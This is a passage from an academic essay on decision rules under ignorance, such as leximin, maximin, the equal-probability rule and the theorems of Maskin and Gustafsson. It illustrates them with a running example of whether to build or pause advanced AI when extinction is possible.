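In the running table, Build's total is 9 and Pause's is 6, so equal weighting chooses Build, as leximin does. If Pause scores 4.5 twice instead, the totals are equal. If it scored 4.4 twice, Build would win by 9 to 8.8, and if it scored 4.6 twice, Pause would win by 9.2 to 9. The ordinal ranking is the same in these last two cases, because 4.4 and 4.6 both lie between 4 and 5. Ordinality therefore rules out equal weighting, which chooses differently in the two cases, but not leximin, which chooses Pause in both.

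d'Aspremont and Gevers found the same contrast among rules for ranking social arrangements. Utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and leximin can satisfy all the same axioms in their comparison except the one about measurement. The utilitarian planner compares gains and losses between people but not levels of welfare, and the leximin planner compares levels but not gains and losses. On this analysis, a dispute between the two rules is at bottom about which comparisons are possible or permissible.

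In *Consistency in collective decision-making under uncertainty*, Gonzalez and Huynh (2026) first combine each person's welfare across states into a single number, and society then chooses on the basis of those numbers. Their main axiom requires that if society would select the same options whichever state held, it must also select them before anyone knows the state. With continuity and other standard conditions, this axiom forces society to use the same method across people as each person uses across states. One set of further conditions leaves a family of averages, and another leaves only maximin and maximax.

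This result offers a reason to extend a view about fairness to choices under ignorance, a step that Rawls refused to take for maximin. It cannot support leximin, because the model assumes continuity throughout, but it does allow the moderate caution that Maskin's ordinal axioms exclude. One average in the family takes the square root of each score before averaging, which gives extra weight to low outcomes. The square roots add up to about 4.236 for Build (0, 4 and 5) and about 4.243 for Pause (0, 4.5 and 4.5), so this average narrowly favours Pause, while plain averaging gives a tie.

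### Characterizations without a list of states

The set-based version of leximin has axioms of its own. Pattanaik and Peleg prove that four conditions single it out when there are at least four possible outcomes and no two are equally good, as with 0, 3, 4 and 5:

- adding an outcome better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes it worse;
- if two sets have no outcome in common, adding the same new outcome to both does not change their ranking;
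- if one set is better than another, it remains so after the chooser adds to both an outcome worse than everything in either;
- only the order of the outcomes matters, not their identity.

When some outcomes are equally good, the proof needs a fifth condition: if a single certain outcome is better than each of two sets, it must also be better than the two sets combined.

Build ranks above Pause by the first and third conditions. Without extinction, Build's outcomes are {4, 5} and Pause's are {3}. By the first condition, {4, 5} is better than {4}, which is better than {3, 4}, which is better than {3}. Extinction is worse than any of these outcomes, so by the third condition, adding it to both sets preserves the ranking, and {0, 4, 5} is better than {0, 3}.

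The third condition makes the rule pessimistic. It preserves the ranking of two sets when an outcome worse than any in either set is added to both. Pattanaik and Peleg show that applying the condition to a common best outcome instead gives leximax. Under the set-based leximin rule, adding a common best outcome can reverse a ranking. The rule puts {3, 4} above {3}, but after 5 is added to both, it puts {3, 5} above {3, 4, 5} because the second-worst outcome is 5 in the former and 4 in the latter.

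*A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) adopts an axiom that forbids such reversals. If every outcome of one option is at least as good as every outcome of another, the first option must still be at least as good as the second after the same outcome is added to both. The paper's only other axiom is that removing options from a menu does not change the ranking of those that remain. Together, the two axioms imply Arrow and Hurwicz's conclusion that only the best and worst outcomes count, but in a framework that has no states to split.

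Build again illustrates the reasoning. Every outcome in {5} is at least as good as every outcome in {4, 5}, so after adding 0 to both sets, {0, 5} must be at least as good as {0, 4, 5}. Likewise, every outcome in {0, 4} is at least as good as the one in {0}, so after adding 5 to both, {0, 4, 5} must be at least as good as {0, 5}. The two sets are therefore equally good, and the 4 makes no difference.

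Ben Larbi and colleagues' axioms permit a different lexical extension of maximin, which compares the worst outcomes and then, if they tie, the best. This rule selects Build in the running table because 5 is better than 3. A pessimist can therefore break maximin's ties without comparing the second-worst outcomes. Comparing them requires a reason to care about the middle of the list, and for leximin that reason is strong dominance.

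A chooser who weakens transitivity can keep state-splitting invariance by using the protective criterion, which Barberà and Jackson characterized alongside maximin and leximin. By requiring transitivity only of strict preferences, Congar and Maniquet can combine this invariance with a strong form of dominance, Savage's independence condition and a condition about changes of scale. Exactly three rules satisfy all of these conditions, and again one of them is optimistic: the protective criterion, an optimistic counterpart that they call "hazardous", and a combination of the two. The protective criterion ties Build and Pause, so it doesn't help a chooser who needs a verdict between them.

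### Symmetry and ordinality in the choice about AI

Symmetry, strong dominance and transitivity are enough to rank Build above Pause in the running table, so someone who accepts the scores but rejects that ranking has to give up one of the three. Strong dominance is hard to give up, because an option that is sometimes better and never worse has no disadvantage, so the dispute is mostly about symmetry.

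In *Original position arguments*, De Coninck and Van De Putte (2024) defend symmetry by appealing to the purpose of a decision table. They argue that if the table describes every outcome correctly, a rational choice depends only on the scores, not on the names of the states. If changing the names seems to matter, the scores are probably wrong.

This defence works for states that differ only in name, but it does not answer someone who thinks that U and O differ in likelihood. Suppose O stood only for the arrival this century of an asteroid large enough to end humanity. Astronomers have good reasons to think that very unlikely, while nobody has comparable reasons about U. Changing the scores would not capture this difference, because extinction by AI would be no worse than before, only more likely, and a table for decisions under ignorance does not record likelihoods.

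Gustafsson argues that symmetry does not, in general, tacitly assume equal probabilities. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule also satisfy symmetry, and neither ranks options as if all states were equally likely. But in the running table, symmetry and strong dominance together give the same verdict as equal probabilities would, whatever the exact size of the scores.

De Coninck and Van De Putte acknowledge a limit to representing all ignorance by a single list of states. They model Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles for society without knowing who they will be. Their list pairs every state of the world with every way of assigning people to places in society. They prove, roughly, that an argument of this kind can support a social rule only if the rule disregards who gets what and in which circumstances. This excludes some rules that many would consider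 fair, such as averaging each person's prospects across the states and then favouring the person with the worst average. They suggest that a richer model might keep ignorance about oneself separate from ignorance about the world. Ignorance about AI and ignorance about outside dangers may also differ too much to belong in one list of interchangeable states.

Ordinality has a different weakness, in that it prevents beliefs about how much better one future is than another from affecting the choice. That suits a chooser who can rank whole futures but has no idea how far apart they are. When extinction is a possible outcome, though, many people believe they know something about the distances. They may think that the gap between extinction and survival is far larger than the gap between two tolerable futures, or that a future with controllable AI would be far better than all the alternatives. In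 the 4.5 version, leximin chooses Pause even if the 5 represents a future vastly better than anything else in the table and the difference between 4 and 4.5 is barely noticeable.

The usual argument for ordinality is that it demands less information, because it doesn't require comparing gains and losses. In the case of welfare, d'Aspremont and Gevers thought this saving was illusory once a planner can compare different people's levels of welfare. The same point applies to Build and Pause. To score surviving the outside danger above life without AI, a chooser has to weigh the losses from the danger against the benefits that AI brings afterwards. Someone who can do that probably has at least a rough idea of how large those losses and benefits are, and would need a further reason to ignore it.

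## Why a tiny difference between catastrophes can decide everything

Under leximin, any improvement in the worst outcome outweighs every loss in the better outcomes, even if the improvement is too small for anyone to notice. The ranking can also change abruptly when that improvement reaches zero. For example, an option that scores 1/n in one state and 1 in the other two beats an option that scores 0, 5 and 5 for every positive whole number n, but it loses if the 1/n is replaced by 0.

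| n | First option | Second option | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 5, 5 | first | first |
| 10 | 0.1, 1, 1 | 0, 5, 5 | first | first |
| 1,000 | 0.001, 1, 1 | 0, 5, 5 | first | first |
| limit | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 5, 5 | tie | second |

The first option wins for every n, because 1/n is always more than 0. As n grows, its scores approach 0, 1 and 1. At that limit the worst outcomes tie at 0, so leximin compares the next-worst outcomes, 1 and 5, and the second option wins. Continuity rules out this reversal. In the version that Maskin uses, if the chooser may select an option at every step of a converging sequence, they must also be allowed to select it at the limit.

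Maximin passes this test because the two options tie at the limit, so the chooser may still select the first. It passes in every other case too, because the worst score can't change by more than the largest change in any single score. If one option's worst outcome is at least as good as another's all the way to the limit, it is therefore at least as good at the limit. The same bound applies to the score at each position in leximin's ordered list. Leximin's choice can still jump because leximin compares the next position only when the scores at the current one are exactly equal.

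The same thing can happen to Build and Pause. Suppose that in O, where the outside danger strikes during a pause, a few people in a sealed shelter outlive everyone else by a year. If this outcome scores slightly more than 0, Pause's worst outcome is better than Build's, and leximin chooses Pause. It still chooses Pause if the people in the shelter survive for only a month or a day. If they die with everyone else, leximin chooses Build.

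### The jump and the size of differences

Someone who finds this absurd may object to the jump or to letting one extra day in a shelter outweigh everything else in the table. Only the first objection counts against leximin in particular. Maximin also ranks (0.001, 1, 1) above (0, 5, 5), and would do so even if each 5 were a million. The two rules agree whenever the worst outcomes differ, so switching to maximin to avoid the jump changes only the verdict at the limit, where the worst outcomes are equal and maximin gives a tie.

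Few rules avoid the jump. In 2002 Uzi Segal and Joel Sobel proved that a continuous ranking with at least three positions must take one of three forms if it treats positions symmetrically, never counts an improvement as a loss, and satisfies a partial form of separability and one more technical condition. It depends only on the worst outcome, or only on the best, or it gives each outcome a value and adds up the values. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (2022) restates the theorem with a weaker condition in place of continuity. Strong dominance rules out the first two forms. So a chooser who accepts these conditions and wants neither the jump nor maximin's ties has to let a large enough gain in one state make up for a loss in another.

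### Bostrom's party

Maximin ignores how small the difference between two worst cases is, and Bostrom (2013) joked about the result in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Nobody can rule out extinction completely. A vacuum phase transition, which is a change in the physical state of empty space, might have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach us at any moment. Every option therefore has extinction as its worst case, so maximin favours whichever option brings the most benefit if extinction is about to happen. By that standard, Bostrom wrote, we should all start "partying as if there were no tomorrow". He found this implausible and proposed maxipok instead.

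Suppose that doom will either arrive in a year or never arrive, and that nobody can affect which happens. People can spend the year preparing for other dangers or enjoying themselves.

| | Doom in a year | No doom |
|---|---|---|
| **Prepare** | 0 | 5 |
| **Party** | 0.01 | 1 |

Maximin and leximin both favor Party because of the 0.01. If every extinction scores exactly 0, however people spend their last year, the two options tie under maximin, and leximin favors Prepare. Bostrom's conclusion therefore requires a scale fine enough to reflect what happens before extinction. Such a scale is hard to reject, since a happy last year seems better than an anxious one.

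If doom could come at any moment, leximin can favor partying over preparing even though maximin ranks them equally. In the worst case, doom comes at once, before the party has started, so both options are equally bad and maximin ties them. Leximin then compares the next-worst case, in which doom comes after a day. A day of partying might score 0.002 and a day of preparing 0.001, so leximin ranks partying higher without reaching the case in which nobody dies.

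Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic would exclude the vacuum transition, but not uncontrollable AI or an engineered plague, if those are credible. The argument then applies to Build and Pause. Under Build, people might enjoy a few years of better medicine before AI kills them. Under Pause, they might live a few ordinary years before the plague. Two histories that differ in their dates, in how much people suffer and in what they do beforehand will hardly ever be exactly equally good, so a fine scale removes the tie that leximin was meant to break. If extinction scores 0.02 under Build and 0.01 under Pause, leximin selects Build, and if the scores are reversed it selects Pause, regardless of the 3s, 4 and 5.

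Bostrom's figures give an idea of how much a rule that compares final years first can leave out. Suppose the better of two final years is worth an extra year of good life to each of 8 billion people. The total gain is about 100 million eighty-year lives. Bostrom's most conservative estimate of the loss from extinction is 10^16 lives, based on a billion people living on earth at a time for a billion years. That loss is 100 million times as large as the gain, but it affects the rule's ranking only if the final years are exactly equal.

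### Why one number is not enough

Many rules for ranking options amount to giving each option a number and choosing the highest. Under maximin, that number is the option's worst score. No such number exists for leximin when scores can take any value on a continuous scale (Bouveret and Lemaître, *Finding leximin-optimal solutions using constraint programming*; Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, *Leximin Approximation*, 2023).

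Two states are enough to prove that no assignment of real numbers to options can represent leximin's ranking. For every real number r between 0 and 1, take the options (r, 4) and (r, 5). Leximin ranks (r, 5) higher, so it must be assigned a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two assigned numbers. If s is greater than r, leximin ranks even (s, 4) above (r, 5), so the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r. Every r therefore needs its own gap, and each gap contains at least one fraction that no other gap contains. A single endless list can hold all the fractions, but Georg Cantor proved that no such list can hold every real number between 0 and 1, so there are too few fractions for all the gaps.

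According to Blume and colleagues' summary, the economist John Chipman showed in 1960 that anyone who can rank all their options consistently can represent the ranking by giving each option a sequence of numbers, possibly an infinitely long one, instead of a single number. The sequences are then ranked in the order a dictionary uses for words. For leximin, the sequence is the ordered list, which is 0, 4, 5 for Build and 0, 3, 3 for Pause.

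Melvin Hausner had proved a related theorem for lotteries in 1954. The standard axioms of expected utility include a continuity condition, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes what remains without it. The chooser still computes expected utilities, but each lottery has several, ranked by priority. Blume and colleagues illustrate this with an investor who fears bankruptcy. The first utility is 1 if the investor stays solvent and 0 otherwise, and the second rises with wealth. The investor therefore minimises the probability of ruin and compares expected wealth only when two gambles are equally likely to ruin them. As with leximin, any difference in the first comparison, however small, overrides the second. But among equally safe gambles this rule considers how much wealth is at stake, whereas leximin ignores the size of differences at every position.

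### Leximin as a sum

If outcomes fall into a finite number of levels, a single number is enough after all. With n states and levels from 0 to K, leximin is equivalent to giving level k the value

v(k) = −(n + 1)^(K − k)

and choosing the option with the highest total over the states. The running table has three states and levels 0 to 5, so each value is four times the one above it.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
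|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value** | −1024 | −256 | −64 | −16 | −4 | −1 |

Build scores 0, 4 and 5, for a total of −1024 − 4 − 1 = −1029. Pause scores 3, 0 and 3, for a total of −16 − 1024 − 16 = −1056. Build wins because its total is higher, and it also wins under leximin. If Pause's 3s become 5s, its total rises to −1026 and Pause wins, as it does under leximin.

The formula works because a single state at one level adds a larger penalty than all n states together at the next level up. Three states at level 1 add a penalty of 768, while one state at level 0 adds 1024. So once the equal outcomes at the bottom of two lists cancel out, the first difference decides the comparison, whatever the outcomes above it. Bouveret and Lemaître give a version with n in place of n + 1, which also works with two or more states. *Relationships between qualitative and quantitative scales for aggregation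 operations* describes such values as a super-increasing sequence, in which each number is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones.

Dividing the totals by three turns them into expected utilities with a probability of 1/3 for each state. In *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, Fargier and Sabbadin (2003) similarly conclude that a wider class of rules that generalise leximin are special kinds of expected utility, even though a chooser can apply them just by comparing outcomes. A person following leximin need not believe that the states are equally likely, but on a finite scale they choose exactly as if they gave every state equal weight and were extremely averse to bad outcomes.

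The verdict on AI depends heavily on the equal weights. With them, the extinction in U almost cancels the extinction in O, so the choice depends on the much smaller differences among the other outcomes. If the values stay the same but the probabilities of U, O and N become 35, 33 and 32 percent, Build's expected utility is about −360 and Pause's is about −349. The two-point difference between U and O is enough to reverse the choice from Build to Pause.

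On a scale of six levels, the aversion is less steep than one might expect. Someone with these values would give up a certain 3 for a chance of a 5 as long as the risk of extinction was below about 1.5 percent. If the chooser scores the same outcomes in tenths of a point, which makes 51 levels, the formula gives extinction a value of −4^50, and the acceptable risk falls below one in a billion billion. It falls because leximin requires even a tenth of a point at the bottom to outweigh everything above it. A finer scale therefore makes the chooser more averse to extinction, even though they have learned nothing new about how bad it is.

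Other sums approach leximin without reaching it. In the chapter *Cardinal Welfarism*, the economist Hervé Moulin describes a family of rules that starts with simple addition and gives increasing weight to low scores, with leximin as its limit. In *Lexicographic Optimization*, Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024) study another family, in which a score of x causes a loss of e^(−cx) and the chooser minimises the total loss. A larger c gives more weight to low scores. The values in the table above follow the same pattern, with c equal to about 1.39.

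With c fixed at that value, such a rule handles the opening example without a jump. The option (0, 5, 5) has a total of −1026. The total for (1/n, 1, 1) is −768 when n is 1, −1024 when n is 2 and −1157 when n is 3, and it keeps falling towards −1536 as n grows. The chooser prefers (1/n, 1, 1) when its worst outcome is 1 or 1/2, switches to (0, 5, 5) when it is 1/3, and keeps that preference for all larger n and at the limit.

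No fixed c can match leximin in every case. In one of their proofs, Abernethy and colleagues use the options (ε, ε, 1) and (0, 2/3, 2/3), where ε is a small positive number. Leximin prefers the first, despite near-disaster in two states, because the second has a slightly worse disaster in one. If ε is 0.001, minimising the total loss gives the same answer only when c exceeds about 693. If ε is a millionth, c has to exceed about 693,000.

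### Is the jump a fault?

Defenders of lexical priority can accept all of this and deny that it is an objection. If one consideration has absolute priority, the others matter only when the options are exactly tied on it. Similarly, a committee chair who votes only to break ties has no influence when one side leads by a single vote, but decides the outcome when the votes are equal. In the opening example, the first option has a better worst outcome for every n but not at the limit, so the reason for preferring it no longer applies there.

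Defenders can also question continuity itself. Blume and colleagues connect it with an old idea in economics, that enough of one good can always compensate for losing some of another. Anyone who gives extinction lexical priority denies this, so citing continuity against them assumes what is in dispute. Blume and colleagues also report the view that theorists adopted continuity more for mathematical convenience than because it describes how people choose.

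This is a good reply for someone who knows whether two worst outcomes are equal. The committee can know this by counting votes, but scores for catastrophes are at best rough estimates. Suppose no score is off by more than 0.01. Someone using maximin may then pick the wrong option, but its true worst-case score will be at most 0.02 below the highest available. Small errors in the scores therefore lead to only small losses by maximin's own standard.

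Leximin offers no such protection when the worst outcomes are truly equal, which is the case it was introduced to handle. Suppose both extinctions in the running table have a true value of exactly 0, and the chooser estimates them with small, independent random errors from the same distribution. The estimates will almost never match, and each is equally likely to be higher, so the chooser will pick Build half the time and Pause half the time. More careful estimates don't help unless they remove the error completely, and whether Build's second-worst outcome is 4 or 4 million makes no difference. Errors of 0.01 would do no harm if the worst outcomes really differed by 1, so leximin is most sensitive to error when they tie.

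Computer scientists face the same difficulty when they program leximin. The usual procedure works through the positions one at a time, starting with the worst. Hartman and colleagues give an example in which the exact answer is (1, 2, 3). Allowing a worst score of 0.9 might make an option such as (0.9, 1000, 1000) available, so a small allowance at the first step can greatly change what is possible at the second. Abernethy and colleagues construct a set of options for which any error at the first step, however small, can lead to a final answer whose best score is 1/2 instead of 1. They also prove that sufficiently small errors do little damage when the options include every blend of a finite number of alternatives, but that doesn't help a chooser who must either build or pause.

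A defender's best response is probably to score catastrophes coarsely and put all extinction on one level. Ties are then exact by the chooser's definition, and nobody has to estimate extinction to the nearest hundredth. Continuity is no longer a problem, since scores on a finite scale cannot get ever closer to 0 without reaching it. *Relationships between qualitative and quantitative scales for aggregation operations* independently supports coarse scales on the grounds that people can make sense of only a few levels. Ignoring differences below a threshold has a similar purpose but brings its own difficulties.

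Maskin's main theorem for leximin requires infinitely many levels, so it does not cover the coarse scale. In practice, small differences can still decide the choice at the boundaries between levels. Suppose that in O a few thousand people survive the outside danger during a pause but never rebuild. If the chooser counts this as extinction, Pause's total is −1056 and Build wins. If the chooser puts it one level higher, Pause's total is −288 and Pause wins easily.

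Bostrom's categories allow either classification. He lists both extinction and permanent stagnation as kinds of existential catastrophe, and permanent stagnation includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. He calls the different kinds "of comparable seriousness", which is precise enough for most purposes, but someone using leximin has to decide whether "comparable" means equal.

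## How dividing up the possibilities changes the verdict

State U in the running table covers every way advanced AI could prove uncontrollable. A more careful chooser might separate two of them. In a takeover, the AI system pursues its own aims and people cannot stop it. In a misuse disaster, a small group seizes a system that nobody else can shut down and uses it in a way that kills everyone. If these two cases together make up U, Build leads to extinction in both and Pause scores 3 in both.

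| | Takeover | Misuse | O: outside danger | N: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| **Pause** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Sorted from worst to best, Build's outcomes are now 0, 0, 4, 5 and Pause's are 0, 3, 3, 3. The worst outcomes tie, but Build's second-worst is 0 and Pause's is 3, so leximin ranks Pause higher. It ranked Build higher when the same dangers were counted as a single possibility. The ranking changed even though we have no new information about AI and no outcome has become better or worse.

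The chooser could have divided the outside danger instead, perhaps into an engineered plague and an asteroid. Pause would then have two extinction states and Build only one, so Build would still win.

| States listed | Build, sorted | Pause, sorted | Leximin chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, O and N | 0, 4, 5 | 0, 3, 3 | Build |
| U in two parts | 0, 0, 4, 5 | 0, 3, 3, 3 | Pause |
| O in two parts | 0, 4, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | Build |
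| U and O in two parts each | 0, 0, 4, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 | Build |
| U in three parts, O in two | 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | Pause |

Leximin ranks the option with fewer extinction states higher. When the numbers are equal, as in the first and fourth rows, the next-worst scores decide, and Build wins by 4 to 3. An AI safety researcher could probably name ten ways for AI to escape control, and a virologist could name ten pathogens. If each describes the dangers they know best in the most detail, leximin will favor pausing under the safety researcher's description and building under the virologist's.

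These reversals happen only when the worst outcomes tie, because dividing states cannot change which option has the better worst outcome. But people use leximin to break these ties, so its answer can depend on how the states are divided in the very cases where they need it.

State-splitting invariance rules out such reversals. Maskin thinks this condition captures complete ignorance better than any other, and remarks that many different lists of states could describe the same world. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) illustrates the condition with an investor who divides one state by whether there is life on Mars, which makes no difference to what the investments pay. If the investor gives every state equal probability, learning that Mars is lifeless still changes which investment looks best. The same objection applies to leximin, because dividing U by whether there is life on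 Mars would switch its recommendation from Build to Pause, just as dividing U into takeover and misuse does.

### Gustafsson's impossibility theorem

Critics have mostly raised this objection against the equal-probability rule, also known as the principle of insufficient reason, which compares options by their average scores. Gustafsson gives an example with two states, in which one option scores 8 and 2 and another scores 1 and 7. Their averages are 5 and 4, so the first option wins. If the chooser divides the second state in two, the scores become 8, 2, 2 and 1, 7, 7. The averages are now 4 and 5, so the second option wins.

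On the running table, the equal-probability rule is slightly less sensitive than leximin to how the possibilities are divided. Dividing U in two raises Pause's total from 6 to 9, which equals Build's. Pause has the higher total, 12 to 9, only when the chooser divides U into three.

The economist Ken Binmore took this sensitivity to be fatal to the equal-probability rule. If we are completely ignorant about the states, Binmore asked, why should we treat the two halves of a divided state as separate and equally probable? Gustafsson's answer is that the objection proves too much, because every plausible rule for decisions under ignorance is sensitive to how the chooser divides up the states. The argument is a proof that no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

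- transitivity;
- expansion consistency, which means that adding another option does not change how the existing ones rank;
- pairwise symmetry, which means that if only two options are available, and they differ only by exchanging the outcomes of two states, they are equally good unless one of those states is more probable than the other;
- state-splitting invariance;
- strong dominance.

Binmore accepted the first four conditions and a weaker form of the fifth, under which an option must be better in every state before the chooser has to prefer it. Gustafsson replaces the weaker form with strong dominance, which makes the conditions inconsistent.

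The proof needs only the scores 1 and 2. It starts with two options and two states, where A scores (2, 1) and B scores (1, 2). It then divides the second state and adds a third option, C.

| | First state | Second state, part one | Second state, part two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **C** | 2 | 2 | 1 |

1. Before the division, A and B differ only by exchanging two outcomes, so they are equally good by pairwise symmetry.
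2. After the division, they are still equally good by state-splitting invariance.
3. When C becomes available, A and B remain equally good by expansion consistency.
4. If only B and C were available, they would be equally good by pairwise symmetry, because C is B with the outcomes in the first and last columns exchanged.
5. By expansion consistency, B and C are also equally good when A is available.
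6. By transitivity, A and C are equally good.

But C is better than A in the middle column and equal to it in the others, so strong dominance requires the chooser to prefer C.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* independently reached the same contradiction. Its version does not need expansion consistency because it assumes a single ranking of all options from the start, whereas Gustafsson lets the ranking depend on which options are available. A commenter on the post found the result intuitive, reasoning that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weigh the outcomes between the best and the worst.

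Every rule therefore violates at least one of the five conditions. The table shows how four rules rank A, B and C after the division.

| Rule | Ranking | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | All three are equal | Strong dominance |
| Leximin | B and C are equal, and both beat A | State-splitting invariance |
| Equal-probability rule | B and C are equal, and both beat A | State-splitting invariance |
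| Protective criterion | A ties with B, B ties with C, and C beats A | Transitivity |

Leximin and the equal-probability rule both ranked A and B equally before the division, so dividing a state has made A worse than B.

The proof uses symmetry twice. In the first step, the chooser treats the first state as interchangeable with the whole of the second state, and in the fourth step, with only part of it. Someone who thought the two original states equally likely could accept both steps only if the rest of the second state had no chance of occurring. But Gustafsson's condition is weaker than equal likelihood, and a chooser with no view about probabilities satisfies it in both steps.

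Leximin makes the same two exchanges with the running table. When U is one state, it sets extinction by the outside danger against extinction by uncontrollable AI of any kind. When U is divided, it sets extinction by the outside danger against extinction by takeover alone, which leaves extinction by misuse to count against Build. Each exchange may look fair to someone who has no idea how likely these outcomes are. But the likelihoods of takeover and misuse add up to the likelihood of U, so someone with even a rough sense of the odds would have grounds to refuse one of the exchanges.

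The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, notes that several of the five conditions are controversial. Sen argued that a polite guest can violate expansion consistency by leaving the last apple in a bowl but taking one when there are two. Schwarz also cites Lara Buchak's work on risk aversion as a challenge to strong dominance. He shows that the difficulty remains for an imagined agent who cares only about immediate pleasure and not about manners or risk. One would expect that agent to satisfy all five conditions under ignorance, but the theorem shows that it can't.

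Schwarz draws a broader conclusion than Gustafsson. Schwarz thinks a chooser can always assign probabilities, if only vague ones, and that rules that don't use them are terrible. Suppose two people find a discarded plastic bag in a park. One offers the other a million pounds, unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron with "R.H.S." written on it in green ink, in which case the other must pay a penny. Under both maximin and leximin, the other person should turn the offer down. Listing a thousand other things the bag might contain would not change leximin's verdict, because the worst outcome of accepting would still be a penny worse than the worst outcome of declining.

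### Separating states by their outcomes

If a rule depends on how the chooser divides up the possibilities, the natural response is to look for a correct division. Gustafsson suggests starting with outcomes, and counting two as the same if and only if rationality requires the chooser to be indifferent between them. Two states then count as different if and only if some possible option has different outcomes in them.

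Gustafsson counts every possible option when deciding which states to merge, whether or not anyone can choose it, because counting only the available options would break expansion consistency. Suppose that only available options counted, and that these were Build and Pause. Each has the same outcome in takeover as in misuse, so the two states would merge into U and leximin would select Build. Now add a third option, a badly run AI project whose access controls prevent misuse and little else. It scores 1 in the misuse state and 0 in every other state. Nobody would choose it, but it separates misuse from takeover, so leximin would now select Pause.

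Gustafsson recognizes that this would probably "explode the number of states", because for almost any fact, the outcome of some possible option depends on it. During a pause, a bet on life on Mars would pay off in one part of U and lose in the other, so even that division would count. The same bet would divide N, and other bets would divide each part again. For leximin, this is worse than having a long list of states, because its choice between Build and Pause depends on which has fewer extinction states. If both have infinitely many, there are no two numbers to compare. Gustafsson claims only to show that everyone faces this problem, not to solve it.

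Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts*, starts from a similar idea and describes each state by the consequence that each action would have in it. If Build and Pause are the only actions, U is the state in which building scores 0 and pausing scores 3. Takeover and misuse both fit that description, so they are one state until someone considers an action whose consequences differ between them. Schipper also warns against admitting every act we can write down, because some are incoherent: they assign to a state a consequence that the state rules out. An example would be an option that keeps AI safely under control in a state where no AI can be controlled. So Gustafsson's appeal to possible options needs an account of which options are really possible.

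Schwarz tests the proposal with ravens. Someone who has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, can choose between two deals. The first pays £1 if the next raven is black, and the second pays £1 if it isn't. A raven that isn't black could be white, grey, green and so on, and each colour counts as a separate state because the outcome of some possible option would depend on it. If the chooser gives every state equal probability, the second deal looks better, so the chooser takes it despite having seen only black ravens.

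Schwarz uses this example against the equal-probability rule, but leximin leads to the same bad choice. The first deal pays nothing in many states, and the second pays nothing only when the raven is black. Leximin ranks the second deal higher because it has fewer bad states. Schwarz adds that the number of states is probably infinite, in which case it is unclear whether the proposal makes sense.

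### Counting outcomes instead of states

A chooser who distrusts lists of states can try the set-based version of leximin, which ignores how many states lead to each outcome. Build's set of outcomes is {0, 4, 5} and Pause's is {0, 3} whether U is one state or fifty, so the rule chooses Build in every row of the table of divisions.

In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) give this as one reason for comparing sets, since the number of states with a given outcome may reflect only an "arbitrary subdivision". There can also be too many states to work through. Pattanaik and Peleg give the example of a committee that draws up a shortlist from which a much larger electorate will choose, as in the contests that selected Israel's Eurovision song. The committee could in principle list every way the electorate might vote, but considering which songs could win would be much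 easier.

The set-based rule violates strong dominance. Gustafsson's options A and C score (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) across three states. C is better in one state and worse in none, but both have the set {1, 2}, so the rule ranks them equally. Gustafsson notes that the equal-probability rule has the same problem if it spreads probability evenly over an option's distinct outcomes instead of over the states.

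This failure would matter in practice. Suppose strict access controls could rule out misuse, raising Build's score in that state from 0 to 4, but would do nothing against takeover. Build's scores would change from (0, 0, 4, 5) to (0, 4, 4, 5), but its set would still be {0, 4, 5}. The set-based rule would therefore give no reason to prevent one of the two AI disasters as long as the other remained possible. Leximin would rank Build higher with the controls, because they raise its second-worst score from 0 to 4, which is enough to place it above Pause.

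Pattanaik and Peleg consider recovering some of the lost information by giving each option's outcome in each state its own label and treating all these outcomes as different. They warn that this makes some of their axioms hard to interpret. It also makes the set-based rule depend on how finely the chooser describes outcomes, because their definition counts equally good outcomes separately if they have different labels.

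Suppose that extinction by takeover and extinction by misuse are different outcomes, each worth 0. With every score raised by 1 so that none is 0, Build's list is 1, 1, 5, 6. Pause's list, padded with zeros to the same length, is 1, 4, 0, 0, so Pause wins at the second position. If both disasters count as the single outcome "extinction", the lists are 1, 5, 6 and 1, 4, 0, and Build wins. Dividing states doesn't change the set-based rule's verdict, but a chooser can reverse it by describing extinction as two outcomes instead of one.

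Barberà and colleagues mostly avoid this by assuming that two different outcomes are never equally good. They call the assumption "rather innocuous" when the number of outcomes is finite. But it matters a great deal for Build and Pause, because a chooser who distinguishes extinctions by their causes then has to rank them. If extinction by AI is even slightly worse than extinction by the outside danger, Build has the worse worst outcome and Pause wins at the first comparison; if it is slightly better, Build wins. Maximin, leximin and the set-based rule would all agree, and what happens to the survivors in any state would not affect the verdict.

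Gustafsson's test for outcomes doesn't settle how to classify extinctions. It is hard to believe that rationality requires indifference between a painless extinction and an agonising one, so those would count as different outcomes. But extinctions that differ only in their cause are harder to classify, because someone might reasonably mind more if humanity destroyed itself than if an asteroid destroyed it.

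### Can a chooser fix the list of states?

Leximin needs a partition, which is a division of the possibilities into states that do not overlap and leave nothing out. One proposal is to divide them by causal mechanism, so that dangers count separately when they work in different ways. This would rule out dividing them by whether there is life on Mars, which has nothing to do with how AI might kill anyone. It would probably separate takeover from misuse, because in a takeover the system acts against everybody's wishes, while in misuse it serves the wishes of a few people.

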